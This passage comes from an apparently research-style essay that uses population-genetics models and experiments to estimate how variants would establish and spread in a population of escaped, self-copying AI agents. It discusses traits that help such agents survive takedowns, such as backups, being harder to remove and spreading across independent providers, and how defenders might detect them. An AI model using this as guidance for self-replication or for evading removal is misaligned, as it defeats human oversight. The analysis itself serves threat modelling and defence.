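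| Population when the variant arises | Effective starting share | Share when the population reaches 500,000 | Generation in which it reaches half the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (generation 138) | 0.84% | 3.3% | 615 |
| 10,000 (generation 184) | 0.09% | 0.2% | 890 |
| 100,000 (generation 232) | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1,130 |
| 1,000,000 (generation 400) | 0.005% | not yet present | 1,390 |

The variant that arises among the first 1,000 agents would reach a majority hundreds of generations before the others. But it makes up only about 3% of the agents when the population is at half capacity. Defenders who acted around generation 400, when the population was practically full, would find it in only about one agent in ten. It does not reach 50% until more than 200 generations after that.

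The head start also makes successful variants very unequal in size. Ahmed, Foo and colleagues (2026), in *The Site Frequency Spectrum in an Exponentially Growing Population with Selection*, calculate how many separate lines of carriers reach each size when all have the same advantage. At large sizes, the number of lines with at least j copies is proportional to j^(−a), where a is the ordinary growth rate divided by the carriers' growth rate. If ordinary agents grow by 5% and carriers by 6%, a is 0.83, so about 15% of the lines with at least 1,000 copies have at least 10,000. Without an advantage, 10% would. A few lines, mostly old ones, therefore contain a large part of all carriers.

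Tumors show a similar pattern. *Robust RNA-based in situ mutation detection delineates colorectal cancer subclonal evolution* compares bowel tumors with computer simulations and concludes that their distinct lines of cells arose early or had a large advantage. In the simulations, mutations without an advantage rarely spread far.

### When an early variant can take over

A variant can become the majority during the expansion if it arises almost at the beginning and its advantage is large compared with the growth rate. Suppose one of the first ten agents carries a variant with s/r = 0.4, for instance a 2% advantage with 5% growth. The ratio of variant agents to other agents starts at 1 to 9. Growth from ten agents to a million multiplies this ratio by 100,000^0.4, or 100, so it ends at about 11 to 1 and the variant has 92% of the population. Its share would usually be even higher, because a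 surviving line behaves as if it had started with several copies.

This calculation assumes that the total grows at 5% throughout. If carriers instead grow by an extra 2% without displacing anyone, the total reaches a million sooner, so selection has less time to act. Their share is then about 85%, still a large majority.

In the cancer model from Bozic and colleagues, drivers often have a large enough advantage to become the majority. Take a tumor that grows by 1% per day and acquires drivers at a rate of 0.00001 per cell per day. If a driver makes cells grow 70% faster (s/r = 0.7), their formula with average values gives a tumor size of about 8,000 cells when the first successful driver appears. Cells with that driver make up about 64% of the tumor by the time it reaches a billion cells. If the driver made cells grow only 30% faster, they would make up 3%.

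Bozic and colleagues also find that a driver is usually either very rare or nearly universal when someone examines the tumor. For all realistic parameter values, the chance that between 20% and 80% of the cells carry it is below 60%. A survey of an escaped AI population might likewise show no common variant even though one was already on its way to a majority.

However, a successful new variant is very unlikely to arise among the first ten agents. With U = 0.00001 and s/r = 0.4, the formula for steady growth gives an average of 0.00028 successful variants by the time the population reaches ten, or about one in every 3,600 expansions. Even if agents edited themselves so often that U was a thousand times higher, about three quarters of expansions would produce no successful variant by that point.

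Early takeover is more plausible if the agents already differ when they escape, because no new variant has to arise. If one of ten escaping agents has a better prompt or an extra tool that gives it a 2% advantage, its line has about a 13% chance of surviving when the population grows by 5% per generation. The mix of agents that escape could therefore matter more than any variant that arises as the population grows.

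### Advantages that last only while there is room

Some advantages depend on growth. A variant that quickly finds and occupies unused machines may gain share while such machines are plentiful and lose this advantage once they run out. In that case, it can spread by selection only during early expansion.

Bozic and colleagues include this case in a version of their model in which tumor growth slows toward a limit. The driver multiplies both the growth rate and the slowdown, so carriers and ordinary cells stop growing at the same time. The driver's share then levels off instead of approaching 100%. If a 1% variant in the example population had this kind of advantage and arose at 10,000 agents, it would make up only about 0.2% of the population when the expansion ended. After that, its share would change only by drift. Bozic and colleagues caution that if cells keep dying and being replaced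 at the limit, the less fit type may still disappear.

A growth-dependent advantage can also turn into a disadvantage. Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics*, tested this with lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*. Lambda can either insert itself into a bacterium's genome, so that the bacterium copies it when dividing, or kill the bacterium and release new virus particles. They mixed equal numbers of the ordinary virus and a mutant that killed its hosts more often, both already inside bacteria.

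When only 1% of the bacteria were infected at the start, the mutant quickly outnumbered the ordinary virus because its particles could easily find new hosts. Its share began to fall after about seven hours, and by about ten hours nearly all the bacteria were infected. When all the bacteria were infected at the start, the mutant's share fell from the beginning. In a second experiment, its peak share was lower when more bacteria were infected at the start. An AI agent that spread aggressively but crashed its host machines might also gain share early and then lose it.

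Martin and Steinsaltz (2026), in *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*, show mathematically that takedowns could repeatedly restore such an advantage. Their model compares types that use resources equally well but live at different speeds, so the faster type both reproduces and dies sooner. If the population is at N and grows back to K, the faster type's share x rises by approximately

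(proportional difference in speed) × x(1 − x) × ln(K/N)

A type that is 10% faster and starts as half the population would rise to about 61% as the population recovered from 1% of capacity. Once the population is full, random births and deaths slightly favor the slower type. More frequent and more severe mass deaths increase the speed that selection favors in the long run. Repeated takedowns could therefore keep favoring fast copiers among escaped agents, as long as the survivors could reoccupy the machines.

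### Competition from later variants

An early variant with a lasting advantage can become the majority only if a better one doesn't displace it first. Biologists call this competition between beneficial variants clonal interference. *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference* reports that it is stronger in larger populations and at higher mutation rates, because more beneficial variants spread at the same time. An early variant therefore faces most of its competition after the population has grown, when the variant may still be rare.

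In the example, the full population produces 0.2 successful variants per generation. A newly established variant with a 1% advantage needs about 920 generations to approach a majority, and roughly 180 other variants would establish in that time. In general, the number of other variants that establish is about 2NU × ln(Ns). In the example, this number would be below one only if U were less than about 0.00000005, which is 1/200 of the assumed value.

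"Fixation flux" is then a misleading name for NUP. NUP is the number of variants that would eventually fix if they had no beneficial rivals, but at most one separate line can take over a population that reproduces by copying. *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* (2026) calculates that a new variant is less likely to fix when the established variants around it are more beneficial. When interference is strong, a larger population also adapts only slightly faster. *Traveling waves of selective sweeps* (2009) cites simulations in which the speed of adaptation rises only with the logarithm of population size, whereas NUP rises in proportion to population size.

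A better variant can overcome a long head start. Suppose a 1% variant arises among the first 1,000 agents and survives. By generation 400, when the population is full, about 10% of all agents carry it. A 3% variant then arises in an agent without the first one, and its line also survives. It grows as if it had started with about 17 copies, while the first variant has more than 100,000. But the ratio of its copies to the first variant's rises by 2% per generation, so it catches up after about 440 generations. Each variant then has about 47% of the population, and the first declines from there.

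The early variant would survive this competition if the 3% improvement arose in one of its own carriers. At generation 400, the chance of that is only about 10%, because the variant makes up about 10% of the population. If the variant had already reached 90% during the expansion, the chance would be about 90%.

Variants that rise in laboratory populations often decline later. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* tracked mutations in three evolution experiments. Of the mutations it identified, 63% later fell from their peak share, and more than half of those were extinct by the end of the experiments.

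Interference also slows the variants that win. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* followed one mutation in *E. coli* that was absent from 51 sampled bacteria at generation 500, but present in 14 of 31 at generation 1,000 and 29 of 30 at generation 1,500. Between the last two samples, the ratio of bacteria with the mutation to those without it rose about 35-fold, which corresponds to a net advantage of 0.7% per generation. This estimate is rough because the samples are small. It measures the mutation's advantage over the competitors present at the time, which can be smaller than its advantage over the original strain.

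This assumes that the competing variants are different. If many agents independently make the same edit, their lines add to the variant's share instead of competing for it. Pontz, Stana and Ram (2023), in *Fixation probability and fixation time under strong recurrent mutation*, calculate that a beneficial variant is certain to fix once 2NU reaches 1, where N is the population size and U is the rate at which the variant arises, provided no better variant interferes. If U is 0.00001, a population of 50,000 meets this threshold. In a population of a million agents, the repeated arrivals would also shorten the average time to fixation by about a sixth for a variant with a 1% advantage. An edit that agents discover this often does not need an early start, because losing its first few lines would only delay its spread.

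## Correcting for uneven copying, shared failures and faster copying

The formulas so far assume that each agent leaves a Poisson number of successors, that agents fail independently, and that a better variant leaves more successors per generation. Software could break all three assumptions. One agent might start hundreds of copies while most start none, a provider might delete every agent on its servers at once, and a variant might finish each copy sooner without making more copies per generation.

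### Uneven copying

Variance measures how unevenly agents reproduce. It is the average squared difference between the number of successors an agent leaves and the mean number. Under the Poisson rule, the variance equals the mean, which is close to 1 when the population changes slowly. The variance would be much higher if a few agents found large computing clusters and the rest found nothing.

Haldane's argument still works with a different variance. Let m be the average number of successors that a carrier leaves and σ² the variance. If m is close to 1 and P is small, averaging (1 − P)^j over the possible numbers of successors gives roughly 1 − mP + σ²P²/2. Setting this equal to 1 − P gives

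P ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ² ≈ 2(s + r)/σ²

For s = 0.01 and r = 0.05, P is 0.12 when the variance is 1 and 0.006 when it is 20. Boenkost and colleagues proved the formula for a constant population, 2s/σ². *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a signal-to-noise ratio, with the advantage as the signal and the variance as the noise.

Uneven copying makes successful variants rarer, but those that survive reach a majority sooner. In the earlier example of growth to a million agents, an average of 0.24 successful variants arose by the time the population reached 10,000. With a variance of 20, the average is 0.012. But a surviving line behaves as if it had started with 1/P copies. For a 1% variant that arises at 10,000 agents, that is now about 175 copies instead of 9, so the variant reaches a majority around generation 590 instead of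 890.

The formula fails when growth is fast. If 5% of agents leave 40 successors each and the rest leave none, the population doubles every generation, but a line's chance of lasting is only about 4%, compared with 80% under the Poisson rule. P cannot exceed the share of agents that leave any successors. In such cases, one should put the observed shares of agents with 0, 1, 2 and more successors into Haldane's equation and solve it numerically.

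An investigator with logs of which agent started each copy could calculate the variance directly. The calculation should include only differences due to luck, because differences in copying that successors inherit belong in s. Without such logs, the investigator could estimate the variance from changes in the share of agents carrying a harmless inherited difference, like the garbled comment in Hintze's experiment. If half of 10,000 agents carry it, that share typically changes by about 0.5 percentage points per generation when the variance is 1 and by 2.2 points when it is 20.

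A small sample can miss the few agents that make most of the copies. If 5% of agents make all the copies, a random sample of 50 has an 8% chance of including none of them. If the estimated variance keeps rising as the sample grows, the true variance may be effectively infinite.

*Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (Okada and Hallatschek, 2021) studies this extreme case. In its model, each individual has a reproductive value, which is its expected contribution to the next generation. The chance that this value exceeds n falls as n^(−α). When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not. The P² term in the derivation above becomes a P^α term, and the chance of fixation is proportional to s^(1/(α − 1)). With α = 1.5, that is s², so halving the advantage cuts the chance to a quarter. For the distribution used in the paper, the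 constant is about 2.1, which gives a variant with a 1% advantage a 0.02% chance of fixation instead of 2%. This result holds only in populations much larger than 1/s², which is 10,000 for a 1% advantage.

A variant in such a population succeeds mainly when one of its carriers happens to leave an enormous number of successors. A common type has more individuals and so more chances for this to happen. A rare variant's share therefore usually falls, even when it has no disadvantage, but occasional large jumps keep its average share unchanged. *On the fixation probability of an advantageous allele in a population* (2023) proves for a related model that more extreme skew makes fixation less likely.

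This pattern can be detected from how far the shares of neutral variants move over time. Under ordinary drift, the typical squared change grows in proportion to time t. In Okada and Hallatschek's model, the median squared change grows faster, as t^(2/α). Estimating α from the median's growth in 320 simulated histories with a true α of 1.3 would typically give 1.32, give or take 0.05. The mean is less reliable because it depends on whether the data include a rare large jump.

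No real agent can make unlimited copies, so the variance for escaped agents would be finite. But if the limit were tens of thousands of copies, a few agents could still determine the variance, and a short observation period might miss them.

### Shared failures

Haldane's equation multiplies the chances that separate lines die out, which is correct only if those chances are independent. This multiplication made a variant with a 10% advantage and 50 copies seem almost safe in a constant population. If all 50 agents use one provider, and there is a 10% chance that it will shut them all down, the chance of losing the variant is at least 10%, however many more copies are made with that provider.

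If each of five providers had an independent 10% chance of shutting down its agents, spreading the agents across all five would reduce the chance of losing them all to one in 100,000. But if all the agents had the same security flaw, defenders might remove them everywhere at once. The number of groups that can fail independently therefore matters more than the number of copies.

Otto and Whitlock allow the whole population to shrink at once, but they assume that its future sizes are known. Given those sizes, each carrier's line survives or dies out independently, so multiplying the lines' chances of dying out is correct. If the future sizes are uncertain, a bad generation hurts every line together, so one must calculate the variant's chance of establishing for each possible future and average the results. Putting the average growth rate into the formula gives a different answer, which can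 be badly wrong.

For example, suppose a population has a 90% chance of doubling in each generation and a 10% chance of a takedown that leaves one agent in a thousand. Its average growth factor is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1.8, yet it eventually dies out. Ten typical generations include nine doublings and one takedown, which together multiply the population by 512 × 0.001, or about 0.51, so it halves about every ten generations.

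The average is misleading because lucky populations dominate it. After ten generations, the average population is 357 times its original size, but almost all of this comes from the 35% of populations that have had no takedown so far. Those populations have grown 1,024-fold, but they will have takedowns later.

Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor:

0.9 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 0.001 = −0.067

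This corresponds to a decline of about 6.5% per generation. A variant with a 1% advantage in every generation is certain to die out, although Haldane's equation with a growth factor of 1.8 gives it a 74% chance of lasting. A variant would need an advantage of more than about 7% to have any chance of lasting.

When shared changes are smaller, long-run growth is close to the average growth rate minus half its variance between generations. A population that grows by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, grows by about 3% per generation in the long run. If the standard deviation is 40 points, it shrinks by about 3%.

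In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply this principle to AI lineages, such as model families, whose members share weights and infrastructure. Each generation (one cycle of training and deployment) has a fixed chance of a shock that hits every member at once. After a shock, a lineage recovers through its own efforts or because humans restore it.

Escaped agents could not count on humans to restore them, so the most relevant case is a lineage that must recover alone. In two of Lo and Zhao's simulations, shocks occur in 5% of generations, and a lineage without human help would grow by 50% in each of the other generations. If each shock leaves half of the lineage, it grows by about 42% per generation in the long run. If each shock leaves 0.03%, the lineage shrinks by 2% per generation. The arithmetic mean of the growth factors is about the same in both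 cases, 1.45 and 1.43.

Selection in this model can favor behavior that reduces copying in normal times but protects against shocks. Lo and Zhao's main example is helping humans, which benefits a lineage if humans prefer to restore the systems that helped them. If shocks occur in 2% of generations and helping uses a tenth of an agent's resources, the most successful lineage helps 20% of the time, assuming humans judge perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. Selection stops favoring helping once the lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what humans provide.

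Escaped agents might protect themselves with backups instead. In the takedown example, suppose that maintaining backups lowers a variant's growth factor in good generations from 2 to 1.9 but raises the share of its copies that survive a takedown from 0.1% to 1%. Its average growth factor is lower, at 1.71, but in the long run it grows by 12% per generation while the rest of the population dies out. An investigator who measured it only between takedowns would conclude that it was harmful, with s = −0.05.

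Lo and Zhao's model, like their model of adaptation speeds, leaves out the loss of new variants by chance. Smith and colleagues show that this loss can change which strategy succeeds. In their model of a plant whose seeds can stay dormant, 5% of years are so bad that germinating seeds leave no offspring. Long-run growth is highest when about 80% of seeds germinate each year, but a single newcomer is most likely to establish when far fewer do.

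To estimate an escaped variant's chance of establishing, one can simulate many sequences of growth and takedowns, work backward through each, and average the results. If providers can fail separately, the simulation must track the agents on each provider.

Shared failures show up as losses that cluster in time or by provider. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 5% chance of failing in a generation, about 500 would fail, with a standard deviation of about 22. If 2,000 failed in one generation, the failures would almost certainly have a shared cause.

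Population size also helps separate shared failures from uneven copying. Shared environmental changes have the same effect at any population size, because they affect every individual of a type in the same way (Shpak and Proulx, 2007). Individual luck averages out in large populations. With a variance of 20, this luck makes the growth rate vary between generations by about 4.5 percentage points for 10,000 agents, but by only 0.45 points for a million.

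A record with no takedowns is weak evidence that copies fail independently. If there is a 10% chance of a takedown in each generation, there is still a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 generations. An estimate should therefore allow for takedowns that defenders could carry out but have not yet attempted.

### Faster copying

A variant can spread faster by making more copies in each generation or by finishing each generation sooner. The two can produce the same growth but different chances of establishing. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* (Cui and Yuan, 2018) builds on a 2004 model by Wahl and DeHaan in which each individual has two offspring on average and half of all offspring die, which keeps the population constant. A variant that has more offspring establishes with the usual chance of 2s, while one that grows equally fast through shorter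 generations has a chance of s/ln 2, or about 1.44s. With a 1% advantage, that is 1.4% instead of 2%.

The chance is lower because the benefit arrives late. In this model, a faster carrier leaves as many offspring per generation as any other individual, and gains only when its line fits in an extra generation. With a 1% advantage, that takes about 69 ordinary generations, and most lines die out before then.

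Cui and Yuan, like Kirkpatrick and Peischl, handle changing environments by replacing s with a weighted average over time. Their formula agreed well with exact calculations for advantages of 0.1%, 1% and 2% in a population that initially grew by 1% per generation toward a limit. It underestimates the chance of establishment when the advantage starts far below its long-run average.

The factor of 1.44 does not apply to every kind of faster copying. Bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, release their offspring in bursts. Wahl's *Three surprising predictions from modeling evolution experiments* lists burst sizes from 18 to 125 for 13 viruses. In the burst-death model, each virus waits a random time to infect a cell, then releases a fixed number of offspring, unless something removes it first. If the population is constant and bursts contain 100 viruses, about one virus in 100 reproduces.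 The number of successors per virus then has a variance of 99, so a variant with a 1% higher average has only about a 0.02% chance of establishing.

*Fixation probabilities depend on life history* (2008) uses this model to compare variants that increase the growth rate equally. Variants that improve survival are the most likely to fix, followed by those that burst sooner and then those that release larger bursts. Copying sooner therefore helps more than making more copies, the reverse of Wahl and DeHaan's result. One reason is that larger bursts also increase the variance. Another is that waiting times are random in the burst-death model, so a faster virus can benefit from the start.

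A simpler model shows why survival is so valuable. Suppose each agent copies itself at rate b per day and defenders remove it at rate d, both at random moments. An agent makes b/d copies on average in its lifetime, and the population grows at rate b − d. One agent's line dies out with probability d/b, so it lasts with probability 1 − d/b.

| Type of agent | Copies per day (b) | Removals per day (d) | Copies per lifetime | Growth rate per day | Chance of a lasting line |
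|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Copies more often | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.15 | 60% |
| Harder to remove | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Copies twice as often but lasts half as long | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 | 50% |

The last type grows fastest but is no more likely to establish than an ordinary agent, because the chance of establishing depends on the number of copies per lifetime and its variance. Growth per day determines how quickly a variant spreads once it has established. An investigator who knew only this type's daily growth would therefore overestimate its chance. Recording how many copies carriers and other agents make in a lifetime, and how long they take to make them, would avoid this mistake.

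Whether a variant's chance of establishing or its speed of spread matters more depends on how often beneficial variants arise. According to Smith and colleagues, when beneficial variants are rare, the rate of adaptation depends on how many establish, not on how fast each one spreads. When they are common, several compete at once and speed becomes more important. If escaped agents edited themselves often, a variant that copied itself faster than its rivals could displace them even if it was no more likely to establish.

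The timing of takedowns can also favor particular variants. Wahl reports that in models where a virus takes a fixed time to burst after infecting a cell, small changes in the timing of bottlenecks can greatly change a variant's chance of fixing. Similarly, an agent that usually finished copying just before a regular takedown would have an advantage over one that finished just after it. Viruses also adapt up to about ten times more slowly when a bottleneck removes their hosts along with them, so defenders might slow adaptation more by closing off machines as well as deleting the agents on them.

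## Testing the calculation against simulations and laboratory populations

The most direct way to test these calculations is to introduce a new variant and count how often it establishes. A good test starts with a single copy of a variant whose advantage is known, in a population whose size the experimenter controls. It also needs many repetitions, because the prediction is a probability. Simulations can meet all four conditions, but experiments with living organisms seldom do. The experiments below mostly test whether rare variants die out as often as predicted, without varying the population's growth.

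### Simulated populations

Otto and Whitlock checked their formula for harmful variants with simulations that also covered growing and fluctuating populations. They ran each case a million times, starting with one carrier of the variant in a population of 100. The computer drew each new generation at random from the previous one, with carriers slightly more or less likely to be chosen, until the variant became fixed or died out. The predictions come from Kimura's formula with the effective size described earlier.

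| How the population changes | Predicted, 1% advantage | Simulated | Predicted, 1% disadvantage | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 2.29% | 2.27% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| Grows by 0.1% per generation | 2.45% | 2.41% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Shrinks by 0.1% per generation | 2.14% | 2.18% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Doubles after ten generations | 3.68% | 3.65% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Grows logistically toward 200 | 3.69% | 3.64% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
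| Shrinks logistically toward 50 | 1.61% | 1.64% | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| Swings between 10 and 190 every 10 generations | 1.49% | 1.53% | 0.63% | 0.62% |
| Swings between 10 and 190 every 100 generations | 1.49% | 1.86% | 0.63% | 0.49% |

For the beneficial variant, every prediction except the last is within 3% of the simulated value. For the harmful variant, the predictions are up to 15% too high when the population doubles. The other predictions for the harmful variant are nearly as accurate as those for the beneficial one, except in the last row.

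The prediction clearly fails only for the slow cycle. It uses the harmonic mean, here about 44, which gives too low a chance when a slow cycle is rising. All the simulations began with the population at 100 and rising. In the slow cycle, the population then stays above 100 for 50 generations, which protects the variant for much longer than the five generations in the fast cycle.

Calculating the effective size from the actual starting point raises the prediction to about 1.6%, which closes a third of the gap. The rest of the gap is probably due to the population's small size. Among 100 individuals, drift often determines what happens to a 1% variant before the cycle reaches its low point, so the early rise has a larger effect than the formula accounts for.

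These simulations share the formulas' main assumptions, including a constant advantage and ordinary random variation in reproduction. They show that the approximations are accurate under those assumptions, but not whether real populations meet them.

### When faster growth does not help

Ashcroft, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants*, dropped the assumption of a constant advantage. Their simulations also start with one carrier in a population of 100. The population then grows in proportion to a power of time, t^γ, so it stays constant when γ is 0 and grows linearly when γ is 1. Growth favors neither type. Selection acts separately, as individuals replace one another, and each individual's success depends on which types it interacts with.

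In one version, called a coordination game, individuals do best among their own kind. In the main example, carriers are at a disadvantage below 20% of the population and at an advantage above it, so a single carrier's line can succeed only if drift takes it past 20%.

Moderate growth makes fixation more likely than no growth. While the population is small, drift is strong enough to push some lines past the threshold. As the population grows, drift weakens, and those lines are less likely to fall back. If growth is too fast, drift weakens before the variant can reach the threshold, so selection eliminates it and the chance of fixation is close to zero. The chance peaks at moderate growth only when selection is weak and the threshold is low. Otherwise, faster growth lowers it.

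In the other version, a coexistence game, each type does better when it is rare. In the main example, selection pushes carriers toward 80% of the population and holds them there. Faster growth always makes the variant less likely to die out. But to reach fixation, it has to drift from 80% to 100%, which is very unlikely in a large population. Fixation is again most likely at moderate growth, and when growth is fast, the two types often coexist indefinitely.

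Ashcroft and colleagues also simulated a variant that has an advantage no matter how common it is. Its chance of fixation rose steadily with the population's growth rate, as Otto and Whitlock's formulas predict. The exceptions therefore come from an advantage that changes with the variant's share of the population, not from an error in the formulas.

Escaped agents could have advantages of either kind. An agent that traded information about vulnerable machines only with others of its type would gain little until that type was numerous, so a very fast expansion might work against it. An agent that specialized in hardware others ignored would do best while rare, and might become common without replacing the other types.

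### Worms and fungi

The roundworm *C. elegans* suits this kind of test because researchers can move individual worms by hand and breed lines whose members are genetically almost identical. Chelo et al. (2013), in *An experimental test on the probability of extinction of new genetic variants*, put two or five worms from one line into populations of 1,000 from another. The introduced worms carried a fluorescent protein so that the researchers could count them under a microscope. All the worms reproduced at the same time and each generation started with 1,000 larvae, so the experiment closely matched the usual model of a constant population.

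As Haldane's argument predicts, invaders with an advantage died out less often when the researchers introduced more of them. Invaders with a disadvantage died out more often than those with an advantage. Chelo's guide to the method, *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans*, describes one set of 35 populations that each received two invaders with a strong advantage. After five generations, the invaders had disappeared from 37% of these populations.

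Under the Poisson rule, an advantage of about 17% would produce this rate of loss. But with only 35 populations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 23% and 54%. The same rule predicts a loss of about 54% for two invaders with no advantage, so counting extinctions in an experiment of this size can barely distinguish a strong advantage from none.

Chelo also counts the surviving invaders in several generations, which gives more information from the same populations. A computer simulates 10 million invasions for each possible value of s and finds the value that best reproduces the counts. About 30 populations are enough for an accurate estimate. With only 10, the method underestimates advantages below 10%, because early extinctions look like signs of a weak advantage.

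This method assumes that the model of random loss is correct, so researchers cannot use it to test that model. To do that, they need to measure s independently, usually by letting large numbers of both types compete. That measurement can also be misleading, because the advantage when there are many carriers may differ from the advantage when there are few.

*Fate of new genes cannot be predicted* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that when the researchers started the worm experiment with more invaders, the variant was beneficial below about 5% of the population and harmful above it. Both lines could therefore persist indefinitely, as in the coexistence game. In a competition that started with equal numbers, the invaders would have appeared worse, despite their advantage when rare. Haldane's argument held during the early generations but did not cover what happened later.

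*Model and test in a fungus of the probability that beneficial mutations survive drift* (Gifford, de Visser and Wahl, 2012) describes an earlier test, in which 11 adapted strains of the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans* were introduced into ordinary populations of different densities. Strains survived more often when they had a larger advantage, and less often in denser populations. A model based on how the fungus forms colonies accurately predicted survival for most strains. However, Chelo points out that the researchers did not know exactly how many invaders each population received, and had to allow for this in their analysis.

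A sparse population probably leaves newcomers more room to grow, so the effect of density is in the direction Fisher predicted. But density is only an indirect measure of growth, and the result does not test the size of the effect. The worm experiments kept population size constant, so they did not test growth.

### Bacteria starting from single cells

In *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, Alexander and MacLean (2020) came closer to testing single copies. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin and the other to meropenem. They diluted the bacteria until each culture received an average of one to three cells, then checked which cultures became cloudy within three days. The streptomycin experiments used 96 cultures for each combination of dose and dilution.

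The lowest dose of streptomycin that stops a large population of the resistant strain (the inhibitory dose) was far higher than a single cell could usually survive. At a sixteenth of that dose, a cell's chance of founding a population was 55% to 73% of its chance without the drug, and at an eighth it was 3% to 5%. The drug killed some resistant cells even at these low doses. After seven hours at an eighth of the inhibitory dose, more than 20% of the cells were dead, compared with 3% to 4% without the drug.

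These experiments also tested the assumption that separate lines survive or die out independently. If they do, and each cell establishes with probability P, a culture that receives n cells on average should grow with probability 1 − e^(−nP). With P = 0.04, the chance of growth is 4% for an average of one cell and 95% for an average of 75. Alexander and MacLean varied the starting number of cells about a thousandfold, and a single value of P for each dose fitted all the results.

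Independence also explains why standard laboratory tests miss the problem. They start with about 100,000 cells, so even if only one cell in 25 establishes, the culture is practically certain to grow.

Cells might not be independent if they helped or harmed one another. For example, Alexander and MacLean suggest that cells could protect their neighbors by releasing an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic. Saebelfeld, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance*, studied four strains of *E. coli* that make different versions of such an enzyme. Doses well below the inhibitory level again greatly reduced the chance that a single cell established, both in liquid and on a solid surface. The effect was strongest for highly resistant strains.

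In Alexander and MacLean's main experiments, the resistant cells grew without an ordinary population around them. The experiments therefore varied how well the carriers reproduced, not r in the usual sense. In the formulas, the chance that a carrier's line survives depends on the carrier's average number of successors, (1 + s)(1 + r), whichever factor changes. The results support the idea that growth matters, but they do not show that growth of the whole population has the predicted effect.

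### Growth at the edge of a colony

The formulas also assume that the population is well mixed. In a colony spreading across a surface, only individuals near the edge have enough food and space to keep multiplying, and their offspring tend to stay near the edge. A few individuals that happen to be there can therefore become the ancestors of everyone farther out. Biologists call this allele surfing (an allele is a version of a gene), because the expansion carries along variants near the edge. Neutral and even harmful variants can become common this way.

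Gralka, Stiewe and colleagues (2016), in *Allele surfing promotes microbial adaptation from standing variation*, compared this kind of expansion with well-mixed growth. They started with about 50,000 yeast cells, 2% of which carried a drug-resistance variant. The drug slowed the other cells, so they could set the variant's advantage by changing the dose. Some populations spread across a plate and others grew in well-shaken liquid. Both groups reached about 200 million cells.

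When carriers grew 15% faster than other cells, they came to make up nearly 50% of the colonies on plates but less than 10% of the populations in liquid. The liquid result agrees with the formula for a variant's share in a growing population. The population grew 4,000-fold, which should multiply the carriers' odds by 4,000^0.15, or about 3.5, and raise their share from 2% to about 7%. This check is useful, but the researchers grew only two liquid populations for each growth advantage, compared with 35 colonies.

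Part of the difference is that a colony needs more generations than a liquid culture to reach the same size, because most of its cells have stopped dividing. The number of generations rises with the square root of the final size in a colony, but only with the logarithm of the final size in liquid. Selection therefore has more time to act as the colony grows.

Luck also matters more. Each colony began with about 1,000 carriers, but only a handful produced sectors, which are wedges of the colony that descend from a single founder. These sectors contained almost all the carriers in the final population. With a 15% advantage, one sector contained about 5% of the colony, so ten of that size would account for the carriers' final share of nearly 50%. That would mean about one in a hundred of the original carriers produced a sector. When the researchers started with very few carriers, some colonies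 had no sectors.

Neutral variants formed narrow stripes, while beneficial ones formed sectors that widened toward the edge. Gralka and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a simple simulation that placed each new individual in an empty space next to its parent. When new individuals could appear in any empty space, the beneficial variant's final share was much lower. The location of growth was therefore enough to explain the patterns without modelling other details of yeast colonies.

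Variants that arise during an expansion can also surf, not just those present at the start. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, reports that ten times as many mutations reached high frequency in spreading colonies as in uniform growth. *The Rate of Beneficial Mutations Surfing on the Wave* (Lehe, Hallatschek and Peliti, 2012) uses simulations to study where successful variants arise. A variant is most likely to surf if it arises at the very front, but few individuals live there, so most variants arise farther back. Similarly, each variant that arises early in an expansion has a better chance, but fewer arise then.

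Surfing is an exception to the earlier finding that fast growth leaves a variant's share almost unchanged. Whether it applies to escaped agents depends on how they spread. If an agent can copy itself to any vulnerable machine on the internet, the population is more like yeast in liquid. If agents have to break into one closed network at a time, the first to enter each network may become the ancestor of most agents inside. Its variants would then be common there whether or not they helped it copy itself.

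### The missing test of growth

Together, the experiments support the basic argument that rare beneficial variants often die out and that extra copies protect them. They also support independence between lines, at least for bacteria. No experiment compared how often the same variant, introduced as a single copy, established in growing, constant and shrinking populations. The rescue experiments used declining populations, but their variants resisted the cause of the decline. The evidence for the formula 2(s + r), its logistic version and the formula for a sudden cut therefore comes mainly from mathematics and simulation.

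An experiment on growth would be practical if the variant had a large advantage. A variant with a 10% advantage has a predicted 18% chance of establishing in a constant population and a 33% chance in one growing by 10% per generation. Introducing a single copy about 125 times into each kind of population would reveal this difference four times out of five. With a 1% advantage and 1% growth, each kind of population would need about 1,200 introductions.

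For AI agents, even the constant-size result is untested. Hintze showed with populations of tiny language models that selection can favor better copiers, but did not repeatedly introduce one variant to measure how often it died out. This measurement would be easier with harmless self-copying programs in an isolated test environment than with worms or bacteria, because an experimenter could start with exactly one altered copy, set the rate at which all copies multiply, and record every descendant.

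## A worked estimate for an escaped AI population

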